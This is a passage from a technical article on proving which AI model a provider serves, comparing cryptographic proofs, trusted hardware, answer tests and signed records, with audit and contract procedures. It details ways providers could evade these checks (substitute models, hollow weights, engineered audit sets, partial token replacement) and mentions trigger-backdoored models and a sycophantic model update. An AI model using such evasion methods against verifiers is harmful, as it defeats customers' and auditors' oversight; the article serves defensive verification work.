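Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$, keeping only the remainder after dividing by $p$. The verifier draws each entry of $r$ at random from 0 to $p-1$. If $Y$ contains an error, consider an entry of $r$ that multiplies the error. Once the other entries are fixed, at most one value of that entry makes the error cancel out. A wrong $Y$ therefore passes with probability at most $1/p$, which is about 1 in 2.1 billion for the prime in *Sable*.

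Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices by the ordinary method takes 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. The check detects a single wrong entry as reliably as a thousand wrong entries, whereas checking a random sample of blocks usually misses a single false block.

### From one product to a whole model

A customer of a closed model can't run Freivalds' check, because the check requires $X$ and $W$. It also covers only matrix products, but a model does other calculations between them. A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) deals with both problems. It is a short proof, contained in a single file, that reveals nothing about the hidden data.

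The provider first encodes the weights and commits to the encoded values. Proof systems such as Sable use a Reed–Solomon code, which treats a list of $k$ numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and records the polynomial's values at, for example, $2k$ points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than $k$ points, so changing a single weight changes more than half of the recorded values. A check of 100 random positions misses the change with a probability below $2^{-100}$. The proof also has to show that the committed values are a proper encoding, because the provider could otherwise commit to arbitrary values.

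A method called sumcheck then extends the idea behind Freivalds' check to a whole chain of calculations. It starts with a claim about a random combination of the model's outputs and reduces it to claims about random combinations of the last layer's inputs and weights. Repeating this for each layer, back to the first, leaves a claim about the prompt, which the verifier knows, and claims about the weights, which the provider proves against its commitment.

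For the other calculations, the provider supplies extra values that make checking easy. a16z crypto's *Measuring SNARK performance* gives the example of division. To prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with remainder 2, the provider supplies the quotient and remainder, and the proof only has to confirm that $17 = 3 \times 5 + 2$ and that the remainder is below 5. For more complicated functions, the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

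Working with remainders makes fraud possible. Modulo 7, the product of 3 and 5 is 1, so a provider could claim that the answer is 1 instead of 15. Sable prevents this by proving that the numbers stay within a range where two different results can't have the same remainder.

All these checks need random values that the provider can't choose. In a live exchange, the verifier would send them. To get a proof that anyone can check later, the provider instead computes them by hashing everything it has committed to so far. It can't predict the hash, but it can change a commitment slightly and try again until it gets values that let a false proof pass. The chance of success per attempt therefore has to be extremely small. Sable puts this chance at $2^{-103}$. Even $2^{64}$ attempts, about 18 billion billion, would then succeed with a probability of about 1 in 550 billion.

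The provider can compute these random values alone, so the customer can't use them to tell whether a proof is new. The proved statement has to include the customer's own nonce for that. Leaving the nonce out does little harm if the model always gives the same answer to the same request, because an old proof then comes with the same text that a new run would produce.

To hide the weights, the provider must mix additional random numbers into the encoding so that the opened values reveal nothing. Sable leaves out this step, so enough of its proofs would expose closed weights.

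### Proofs of test scores and proofs on demand

South, Camuto and colleagues, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), described two uses that newer systems share, although the technique then worked only for small models. They pointed out that a better model may cost more to run, which gives a vendor a reason to advertise one model's results and serve another. In their remedy, the vendor first proves its model's output for every test question in the evaluation and includes a hash of the weights in each proof. Anyone can then add up the correct answers and confirm that the same hidden model gave all of them. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the complete package took less than 100 MB.

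If the vendor publishes all the outputs, a competitor could train a copy of the model on them. South and colleagues therefore describe a further proof that adds up the score and reveals only the total. However, the total hides information that an auditor might want. For example, a facial recognition system can have high overall accuracy but do much worse for some groups of people, and only the separate outputs would show this.

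In the second approach, "predict, then prove", the server answers immediately and saves what it needs to produce a proof seconds or minutes later, or only on request. A customer who doubts an answer can demand a proof with the same hash as in the published evaluation. If the vendor can't produce one, it has failed the challenge. A proof covers only the challenged answer, but challenging answers at random also gives some evidence about the others.

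A proof produced after an answer can still authenticate it, because the proof shows that the committed weights turn the request into that text, which is true whenever and wherever the computation runs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) states that the provider proves it possesses a valid record of the computation, not which GPU carried it out. A reseller could have bought the answer from a subcontractor in another country and the proof would still pass, so a customer who cares where its data goes also needs hardware evidence.

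If the vendor produces proofs only on demand, it and the customer also have to settle some possible disputes in advance. A vendor that can't prove an answer may claim that the customer altered the text, so it should sign each request and answer when it replies. It must also be unable to choose the random draws afterwards, because with a suitable choice it could pass off almost any plausible text as a sample from the promised model. The contract should treat a missing proof as a failed one, or the vendor could report a technical fault whenever it had cheated.

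### FlashProve

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge proofs for language models as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, citing a 2024 system. On November 2, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source system that narrows this gap considerably. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page presents it as progress on zkSNARKs, and Clubic's *Anthropic développe un système pour prouver l’identité des modèles d’IA* quotes the company as calling it intermediate progress rather than a finished research programme.

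Anthropic tested FlashProve on an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, using weights that a third party had compressed to 4 bits. The following procedure for a customer combines Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* with the warnings of Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*:

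1. Get the model's commitment, a file of 6.5 MB, and have someone other than the provider vouch that it belongs to the right model.
2. Send the request, and keep the exact text of the request and the answer.
3. Download the proof, which is about 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens.
4. Run the verifier, which takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.
5. Find out which tokens the proof covers and what rule they had to satisfy.

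Since 23 extra threads save only 4 seconds per proof, a customer with many proofs should check them in parallel, one per thread. With enough memory, the machine could check almost 70 proofs a minute instead of 3 or 4.

The provider's work is much heavier. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes. *Sable* reports that one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch. After that, the provider has to commit again. One H100 processes about 110 tokens a second, so a batch of 24 full-length requests takes almost four minutes. Proofs would therefore usually arrive after the answers, as South and colleagues proposed.

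Help Net Security reports that proving took about 72 times the GPU time that the inference program vLLM needed for the same model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. At these rates, proving one request in 100 would add 72% to 94% to vLLM's GPU time. The vLLM baseline covers only the processing of existing text, which is faster than generating it, so for long answers the GPU time for proving should be a smaller multiple of the total.

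According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second with another model, but it hasn't published its code.

The prototype can't yet handle most real conversations because its context is limited to 1,024 tokens. It works only for mixture-of-experts models and hides their weights but not their architecture. Infobae reports that the time needed to generate a proof might also leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later work.

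Customers also have to trust the software that checks the proofs. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol rejects false claims and hides the weights. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test, but the guarantee doesn't cover the C++ version, and the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could expose the provider's weights.

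### Why ordinary answers fail an exact check

Anthropic also scored 192 stored replies from an ordinary floating-point version of the model. Each reply contained at least one token that differed from the integer model's top choice. Ticong points out that this doesn't indicate substitution, since the two versions round differently.

Small differences are enough to explain the result. *Sable* reports that the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match completely with probability $0.932^{100}$, or less than 0.1%, and the expected number of complete matches among 192 such replies would be about 0.2. Real differences aren't independent, and their rate depends on the text, but the calculation shows that high agreement on single tokens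 doesn't imply that whole replies will match.

An honest provider that serves the floating-point model therefore can't prove its answers under the exact rule. It could serve the integer model instead and prove those answers, but that model is slightly different and would need its own evaluation. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, so the provider would have to give up the variety that sampling provides.

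Alternatively, the provider can keep its ordinary model and use FlashProve's more lenient rule, which accepts tokens other than the integer model's top choice if they fall within set limits. Ticong notes that passing this rule doesn't establish how the provider generated the text. If the limits are loose, a similar but cheaper model could write a reply that passes, so the verifier should first test the limits on likely substitutes.

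By default, FlashProve checks only the token that follows the text in the context window, which avoids most mismatches. It treats all the earlier text as input, so the proof doesn't show that the promised model wrote a whole reply. A cheap model could write the first 299 tokens of a 300-token reply, and the proof would still pass if the last token was the one the promised model would have chosen next. The lenient rule can cover every token, and the researchers found no measurable difference in speed. Even then, a provider can cut a reply short, because the shortened text passes as complete.

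### Exact integers or tolerated rounding

Two preprints from the same month as FlashProve, *Sable* from the company MoonMath.ai and Song's own FlashProve-Next, treat rounding in opposite ways. Sable requires the provider to serve an integer model with every rounding step fixed in advance. Its proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random sampling, which takes its random numbers from the customer's nonce.

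Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B, at a cost of 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Its proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in its own inference program. FlashProve's multiple of 72 to 94 uses a different baseline, so the two can't be compared directly. Relative to the number of parameters each token uses, FlashProve proved its model about as fast as Sable proved ordinary models, and 6 to 11 times faster than Sable proved a mixture-of-experts model. Sable's proofs are much larger than FlashProve's, at 106 to 477 MiB.

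Serving the integer model directly looks practical. It generated text about as fast as a common 8-bit version when handling one request at a time, and 79% as fast when handling 32. However, its top choice matched the 16-bit model's at only 86.3% of positions. For the related model Qwen3-32B, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 93.9% to 92.2%. The style of the answers changed far more, with the integer model beginning 527 of its 1,319 answers with a step-by-step discussion, compared with 92 for the original. One existing 8-bit version did so 324 times, so exact proofs aren't the only cause of such shifts. Still, an evaluation of the original model wouldn't describe everything customers would see.

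FlashProve-Next lets the server run the ordinary model. The server commits to the values it computes in floating point, and a later proof checks a random sample of the calculations and of the generated tokens. The proof checks each sampled calculation from the inputs the server committed to, so rounding errors from earlier steps don't build up and it needs to allow only for the rounding in a single step.

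Song, an independent researcher, reports all the results himself. He found no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix and mixture-of-experts calculations on five models. The largest model for which he reports a closed-weight proof with the full number of samples has only 0.6 billion parameters. Proving one of its replies took about 103 times as long as generating it, so Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies. The mathematical argument that his fastest version hides the weights is still incomplete.

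The guarantee also tolerates large deviations. By default, it applies only if at least half of the committed computation in some category is bad, or at least half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. Song writes that a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still be accepted. In a 300-token answer, the provider could replace up to 149 tokens, which is enough to reverse the answer's meaning.

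The threshold is meant to catch providers that cut costs. A provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model makes nearly every calculation for that request incorrect. Replacing only half of the tokens would require keeping both models loaded and would save less. This reasoning is reasonable for a host trying to save money, but the threshold doesn't protect against someone who wants to change a few words.

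The threshold is high because the provider computes its own random samples by hashing and can retry until it gets favourable ones. If half of the computation is bad, 105 random samples all miss it with probability $2^{-105}$, and even $2^{64}$ attempts would succeed with a probability of about $2^{-41}$. If 10% of the computation is bad, the samples miss it about once in 64,000 attempts. One check would very probably catch that, but a provider could keep changing its commitment until the samples missed the bad part. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples in total instead of 315, so each proof takes about 6.6 times the resources. Alternatively, an outside party can supply the random seed after the provider has committed. Song's version of this uses 153 samples, though with a weaker guarantee.

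Some forms of cheating save a lot of computation but stay below the threshold. Song describes a provider that sets the model's internal values for the earlier part of a conversation to zero after the first few layers. Later layers then do correct arithmetic on those zeros. He estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading the conversation, while only about 4% of the computation would count as bad in the proof. He considers the attack exotic and excludes it from the guarantee. Nobody has measured how much it would harm the answers.

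| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that customers must receive | Integer version, for exact checks | Integer version | Ordinary floating-point version |
| What the proof checks | One token, or all tokens under a lenient rule | Every token, the sampling and the stopping point | A random sample of calculations and tokens |
| Largest model with a full proof | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
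| Proof size | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, but not fully proved for the fastest version |

### A valid proof of a misleading test

Even an exact proof does not check the committed weights themselves. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack by Gong, Liu and Li, which exploits systems that reveal a model's architecture but hide its weights. A provider commits to a nominally huge model whose weights are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern, so running it takes little computation. Every proof is valid, but customers who pay for a large model get the work of a small one. An evaluation tied to the same commitment would normally expose this, since a hollow model should perform badly.

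Proofs of a model's evaluation results can also be misleading. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied schemes that prove a hidden model's accuracy or fairness, the kind of proof that South and colleagues introduced. Most of these schemes certify only how the model behaves on a fixed set of audit data, so a provider can engineer the training data to produce a model that does well on that set and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, the certified accuracy was over 99%, but accuracy on new examples from the same source was below 30%.

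The cryptography worked correctly and proved that the model got over 99% of the audit examples right. The mistake was to assume that those examples represented what the model would face in use. That assumption holds only if the provider couldn't prepare for the examples. Luck and colleagues propose a general protocol with a stricter definition of security that covers behaviour beyond the audit data.

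An auditor can apply the rule from Freivalds' check here too, by drawing new test questions at random only after the provider has committed to its weights. The model in the experiment would be expected to get fewer than 30 of 100 new questions right.

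## Choosing a scheme for a given threat

No customer can get a cryptographic proof from an unwilling provider. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences for hosted models, and the ten that use cryptography or trusted hardware to protect customers from the provider all need the provider's cooperation. Customers can deploy six other defences against the provider on their own. Five of these only disguise sensitive text in prompts, and the sixth, model equality testing, checks which model is answering.

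The choice of scheme therefore depends on which change the customer fears and what the provider will agree to. The table compares the four kinds of evidence, assuming that the verifier has the right reference, the chip is genuine, someone has inspected the attested software, and records and proofs cover every token of an answer under an exact or well-tested rule.

| Attack | Answer tests | Committed computation | Trusted hardware | Cryptographic proof |
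|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full substitution | Detects if the server can't recognise the challenges | Detects | Detects if the measurement covers the weights | Detects |
| Quantisation | Detects if the test is sensitive enough for that precision (8-bit copies often pass) | Detects if the deviations stand out from ordinary rounding | Detects if the measurement covers the weights and the loading options | Detects if the copy changes a token in a proved answer |
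| Fine-tuning | Detects if the training changed the answers to the chosen challenges | Detects if the deviations stand out from ordinary rounding | Detects if the measurement covers adapters as well as base weights | Detects if the training changes a token in a proved answer |
| Partial replacement | Detects if the challenges look like customers' requests and there are enough of them | Detects if the verifier checks a replaced answer | Detects if every request goes to attested software that can't forward it | Detects if the verifier demands proof of a replaced answer |
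| Trigger backdoor | Does not detect an unknown trigger | Detects if the verifier recomputes an altered part of the network | Detects if the measurement covers the weights | Detects if the verifier demands proof of a triggered answer |
| Changed system prompt or reasoning effort | Detects if the change affects the tested answers | Detects if the commitment includes the full input and settings | Detects if the measurement or the answer's record includes them | Detects if the proved statement includes them |

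A customer who mainly fears a planted backdoor should prefer hardware attestation of the weights, or demand a proof of every answer that matters. A proof shows that the committed weights give a particular answer to a particular request. A backdoored model usually gives the same answer as the clean one, so a provider that still has the clean weights can use them to prove almost everything the backdoored model writes. The provider gets caught only if someone demands proof of an answer that the trigger changed. Hardware attestation covers the weights themselves, so it doesn't depend on the trigger.

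### Signed API records and combined schemes

Providers could offer signed API records more easily than most of these schemes, because the records require no change to the model. With Guan's AEX, the customer's software adds a nonce to its request. The API hashes the request and the complete answer, signs both hashes and the nonce, and attaches the signature to the response. The customer's software then hashes its own copies and compares them with the signed hashes. If the answer arrives in pieces, the API adds each piece to a running hash, so an intermediary can't drop or reorder pieces or cut the answer short unnoticed. A trusted gateway that rewrites requests, for instance by adding a company's standing instructions, signs a receipt linking the old request to the new one.

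These records are most useful to someone who buys a closed model through a reseller. Suppose the developer signs each answer and the reseller passes it on. The customer's request names a model, and under AEX's strictest setting the signature covers the whole request. If the reseller swaps in the name of a cheaper model, the developer signs the altered request, and the signature doesn't match the request the customer sent. This works only if the customer rejects answers that are unsigned or signed with any key but the developer's.

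A signature gives no such protection against the developer, who can sign an answer from any model. AEX doesn't prove which weights the server used or rule out a hidden prompt. It is also still a prototype. Guan tested it with a simulated provider on one computer, where verification took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of record.

Guan suggests combining AEX with stronger evidence. If an attested program holds the signing key, the signature connects the measured software to each request and answer. An auditor could also run an equality test on signed answers. If the answers don't fit the promised model, the signer or a party upstream of it is responsible, since nobody could have altered the text after signing.

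Token counts need separate evidence, because a hash of the weights doesn't show how much hidden reasoning the model did. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) defines a billing check that a provider could satisfy with cryptographic proofs or attested software.

Two schemes complement each other best if they fail for different reasons. A host that has extracted a chip's key can forge hardware evidence, but a small model on that host still won't answer like a large one, so answer tests remain useful. AFTUNE relies on a TEE, so adding it to hardware attestation may leave the customer dependent on the same chip maker. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) discusses adding random memory challenges and recomputation to TEEs, which would force a dishonest operator to keep several kinds of false evidence consistent. This is plausible but mostly untested. Zhou and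 colleagues found that none of the 120 studies they reviewed evaluated how protections at different layers work together.

### An open-weight model from a reseller

Suppose a company pays a reseller for a 70-billion-parameter open model at 16 bits and sends it 200,000 requests a month. The reseller, or the host it buys from, could save money by using a quantised copy or a smaller model for some or all requests. The company needs to know that the promised 16-bit model produces nearly all of the answers.

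Because the weights are public, the company can start without the reseller's help. It rents a machine, runs the reference model and applies Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test to 100 requests chosen at random from those it has already sent. The test needs only one reply to each request, so the company sends no special challenges that the reseller could recognise. The most demanding step is generating 100 reference answers for each request, or 10,000 in total. A weekly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about one false alarm every two years.

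This test should expose a much smaller model and many 4-bit copies, but it will probably miss an 8-bit copy. If the company needs to detect 8-bit copies, it should ask for activation fingerprints like those in *TOPLOC*, which detected every change of precision in *TOPLOC*'s own tests. The company would receive a fingerprint with every answer and choose afterwards which ones to check. By the earlier sampling formula, about 300 reliable checks a month, or 0.15% of the company's traffic, give a 95% chance of catching a reseller that replaces 1% of answers.

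Fingerprints depend on the text but not on which model wrote it, so a reseller could write an answer with a small model and then pass it through the promised model once to get genuine fingerprints. Processing a finished text takes less time than generating it, so the reseller would still save money. To prevent this, the company can require a fixed random seed and check that the promised model would have chosen the same tokens, as *DiFR* does.

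A reseller without its own servers can supply fingerprints or seeds only if its host does. If the host refuses, the company can buy from another host or accept the risk of being served an 8-bit copy. Even with fingerprints, a reseller that replaces only 0.1% of answers has about a 74% chance of passing each month's checks, but replacing so few saves it very little.

### A closed model approved at one version

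Suppose a hospital has tested and approved one version of a closed model for summarising patient records. The developer gains little by deceiving the hospital, but it may change the weights, the hidden instructions or the safety filters for other reasons. The hospital needs to know that the approved weights and settings produced every summary that reaches a doctor.

A dated version name doesn't show that a hospital's approved configuration is still running. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied an identifier that OpenAI returned with its answers to describe the serving configuration. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, four of them dated versions. The most stable dated version returned 37 different identifiers, and its most common one appeared in only 18.8% of responses.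 New hardware or serving software could explain these changes, so they aren't evidence of new weights. But a hospital can't use such an identifier to show that its configuration has stayed the same. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated.

The hospital's best option is a dedicated deployment on trusted hardware that measures the weights, system prompt and reasoning effort. The measurement should also include feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments, because an operator could change the model's behaviour through any of these. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities when it audited WhatsApp's design for private AI.

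The hospital's software checks the evidence whenever it connects and sends no patient records if the check fails. This protects every request, so the hospital doesn't have to choose a sampling rate. The slowdown may also be small. Zhou and colleagues cite a benchmark of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, in which confidential mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%.

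If the developer offers only an ordinary API, the hospital can collect baseline answers during the approval and test for changes every hour with a cheap method such as B3IT. B3IT failed on endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, so the hospital may need another method for those. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using the reasoning summaries that some APIs return.

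A confirmed change should trigger a new approval even if the summaries still look good. Suppose an update doubles the rate of serious errors from 2% to 4%, and the hospital tests the new version on 200 cases. It would expect four errors from the old version and eight from the new one. If it raises an alarm at eight or more errors, it will wrongly flag the old version about 5% of the time but catch the new one only about 55% of the time. A short clinical test can therefore miss an important decline, so the new version needs as thorough an evaluation as the original.

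The hospital may also have to explain a summary after the developer has withdrawn the model. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, point out that record-keeping duties and commercial model lifetimes follow different schedules. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require providers to keep certain documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. The hospital should save each request, answer, configuration and piece of attestation evidence when it uses the model, because it may be unable to rerun the request later. It should protect hashes as carefully as patient data, because someone could identify a short, predictable request by hashing likely questions and comparing the results.

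The main remaining risk comes from whoever controls the hardware. A developer that owns the servers could extract a key and forge the evidence, though it has little to gain from doing this to one hospital. A mistake in the original approval is more likely to harm patients, and attestation can't reveal it.

### An evaluated model and a deployed one

An auditor who certifies a model for public use has to treat the developer as a possible adversary. The developer holds every version of the model, controls its endpoints and knows which accounts the auditor used. It could submit a cautious model for evaluation and release a cheaper or less restricted one. The auditor therefore needs evidence that every endpoint the certificate covers uses the evaluated weights and safeguards for public requests.

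*Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that their documentation and ordinary API access were generally not enough to verify that they served the model that had been evaluated. Updates made in good faith cause the same problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had evaluated the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

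The technical outlook is better. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. FAR.AI's report on the meeting, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), calls proving which version of a model is running "technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful". Developers have their own reason to want this evidence, because it could also reveal tampering by insiders. But the report warns that current confidential computing is generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, and that many of the approaches aren't ready for large-scale use. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that using TEEs to link a model's training, evaluation and deployment was one to four years away.

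For a model that fits within today's limits, the auditor could combine hardware, signed records and proofs:

1. The auditor runs the evaluation in a TEE, which records a hash of the weights and configuration, and publishes the hash with the results.
2. Volunteers use the public service normally and save the developer's signed record of each request and answer.
3. Every month, the auditor draws 300 of these records at random and asks the developer to prove each answer against the published hash.

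The developer answers the requests before the draw, so it can't know which ones will be checked. As with the reseller, 300 reliable checks give a 95% chance of catching a developer that uses a substitute model for 1% of the volunteers' requests. The volunteers' identities have to stay secret, or the developer could give them the evaluated model and everyone else a substitute. At FlashProve's rates, 300 proofs would take as much GPU time as processing about 22,000 to 28,000 prompts, which is a small load for a large developer.

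FlashProve can't yet handle long conversations, and exact proofs require an integer version of the model. A developer that serves an ordinary floating-point model could use IMMACULATE's committed logits instead. That would take many more audits, because each one is much less likely to catch a subtle change.

None of this covers an endpoint that returns no evidence. Gloria Z points out that a host can start a second virtual machine beside an attested one and run an unmonitored model in it. The certificate should therefore list the endpoints it covers and include an instruction to reject answers that come without evidence. Even then, it won't cover models that the developer uses only internally.

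### What to agree beforehand

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request. Customers who want this right have to negotiate it. The contract should settle at least five points:

- Who vouches for the reference? *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a public agency that signs a list of approved hashes for the model, prompt template, scoring rules and software. The agency puts the list in a public log, so it can't later change what it approved without leaving a trace. In a commercial contract, an auditor should sign the list, or the developer if only the reseller is under suspicion.
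- Which precisions may the provider use? Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, an individual proposal to the IETF that expired on October 2, 2026, offers a useful format. A signed record identifies the original weights, the quantised file and the method, and gives the largest error in each layer. The quantised version still needs its own evaluation.
- How much notice does the provider give of updates? It could announce changes 30 days ahead and run both versions during that time, so that the verifier can collect new reference answers. Urgent security fixes may need an exception, with notice on the same day.
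- Which endpoints does the promise cover? The contract should list regions, account types and any fallback service that takes over at busy times.
- Who pays for checks? The provider could include a fixed number in the price and refund the cost of any extra check that it fails. Penalties for failed checks should be large enough that cheating loses money on average.

Settings need as much attention as weights. The provider of a coding agent, which writes and runs software for a user, may change the system prompt, sampling or reasoning mode without changing the model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing methods, including Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test, on coding agents that honestly ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine permitted configurations. Every method wrongly flagged the provider in at least one configuration.

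When Lu and colleagues compared agents' behaviour with only the default configuration, quadrupling the size of the audit raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%. The larger audits were better at detecting real differences that the contract allowed. Widening the tolerance didn't help either, because three permitted configurations changed the agent's behaviour more than three alterations of the weights did. A tolerance wide enough to accept every permitted configuration missed all three alterations.

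The CertClaim method makes the list of permitted configurations part of the claim. The auditor collects reference behaviour for each configuration and rejects the claim only if no single configuration can explain all the evidence. In 18 test settings, the false-accusation rate was statistically consistent with the 5% target. The method separated quantised copies from honest services almost perfectly but was less reliable when someone had blended the model's weights with those of a closely related model. Its guarantee assumes that an honest provider keeps one configuration throughout an audit, so the contract should require this.

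The customer needs a complete list of permitted settings before testing starts. If the provider may use "any suitable configuration", almost any result will have an innocent explanation.

### After a failed check

A failed check is a reason to investigate, and the verifier shouldn't accuse the provider yet. It can proceed as follows:

1. Preserve the records. Save the exact requests and answers, the times, the accounts, the settings and any signatures. Ask the provider to keep its committed values for those requests, because it may otherwise delete them on schedule. Archive the current documentation and changelog as well.
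2. Repeat the check. Use new challenges in separate sessions, spread over at least a day, and decide beforehand what result would confirm the failure. One changed answer is weak evidence. Ku and Siddiqui asked models for the same decisions three times at temperature 0 and found that, in each model family, 2 of 100 combinations of model and case gave inconsistent decisions. The wording of the reasons varied more often.
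3. Rule out benign causes. Compare the service's current declared configuration with the one archived when the reference was made. Xi documents a model whose stated context limit rose from 1,048,576 tokens in its preview to 1,310,720 in production, and warns that testing a preview against later specifications can produce a false mismatch. Look for new hardware, software or default settings, and test every configuration the contract permits.
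4. Compare another endpoint. Send the same challenges to the developer's own API, an attested endpoint or another host. If only the suspected endpoint differs, the cause probably lies with that host or its settings. If all of them differ from the reference in the same way, the developer may have updated the model, or the reference may be out of date.
5. Ask for stronger evidence about the answers that failed. Depending on the contract, the provider can open its committed records, prove the answers or supply hardware evidence from the time of the requests. New hardware evidence alone isn't enough, because the provider may have restored the promised model since then.

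How the customer uses the service during the investigation depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. The company with the reseller can keep sending routine requests. The hospital should stop using new summaries until it has confirmed the version or approved the new one. If the provider can't supply the evidence it agreed to keep, this should count as a failed check under the contract, even though the customer may never learn which model answered.
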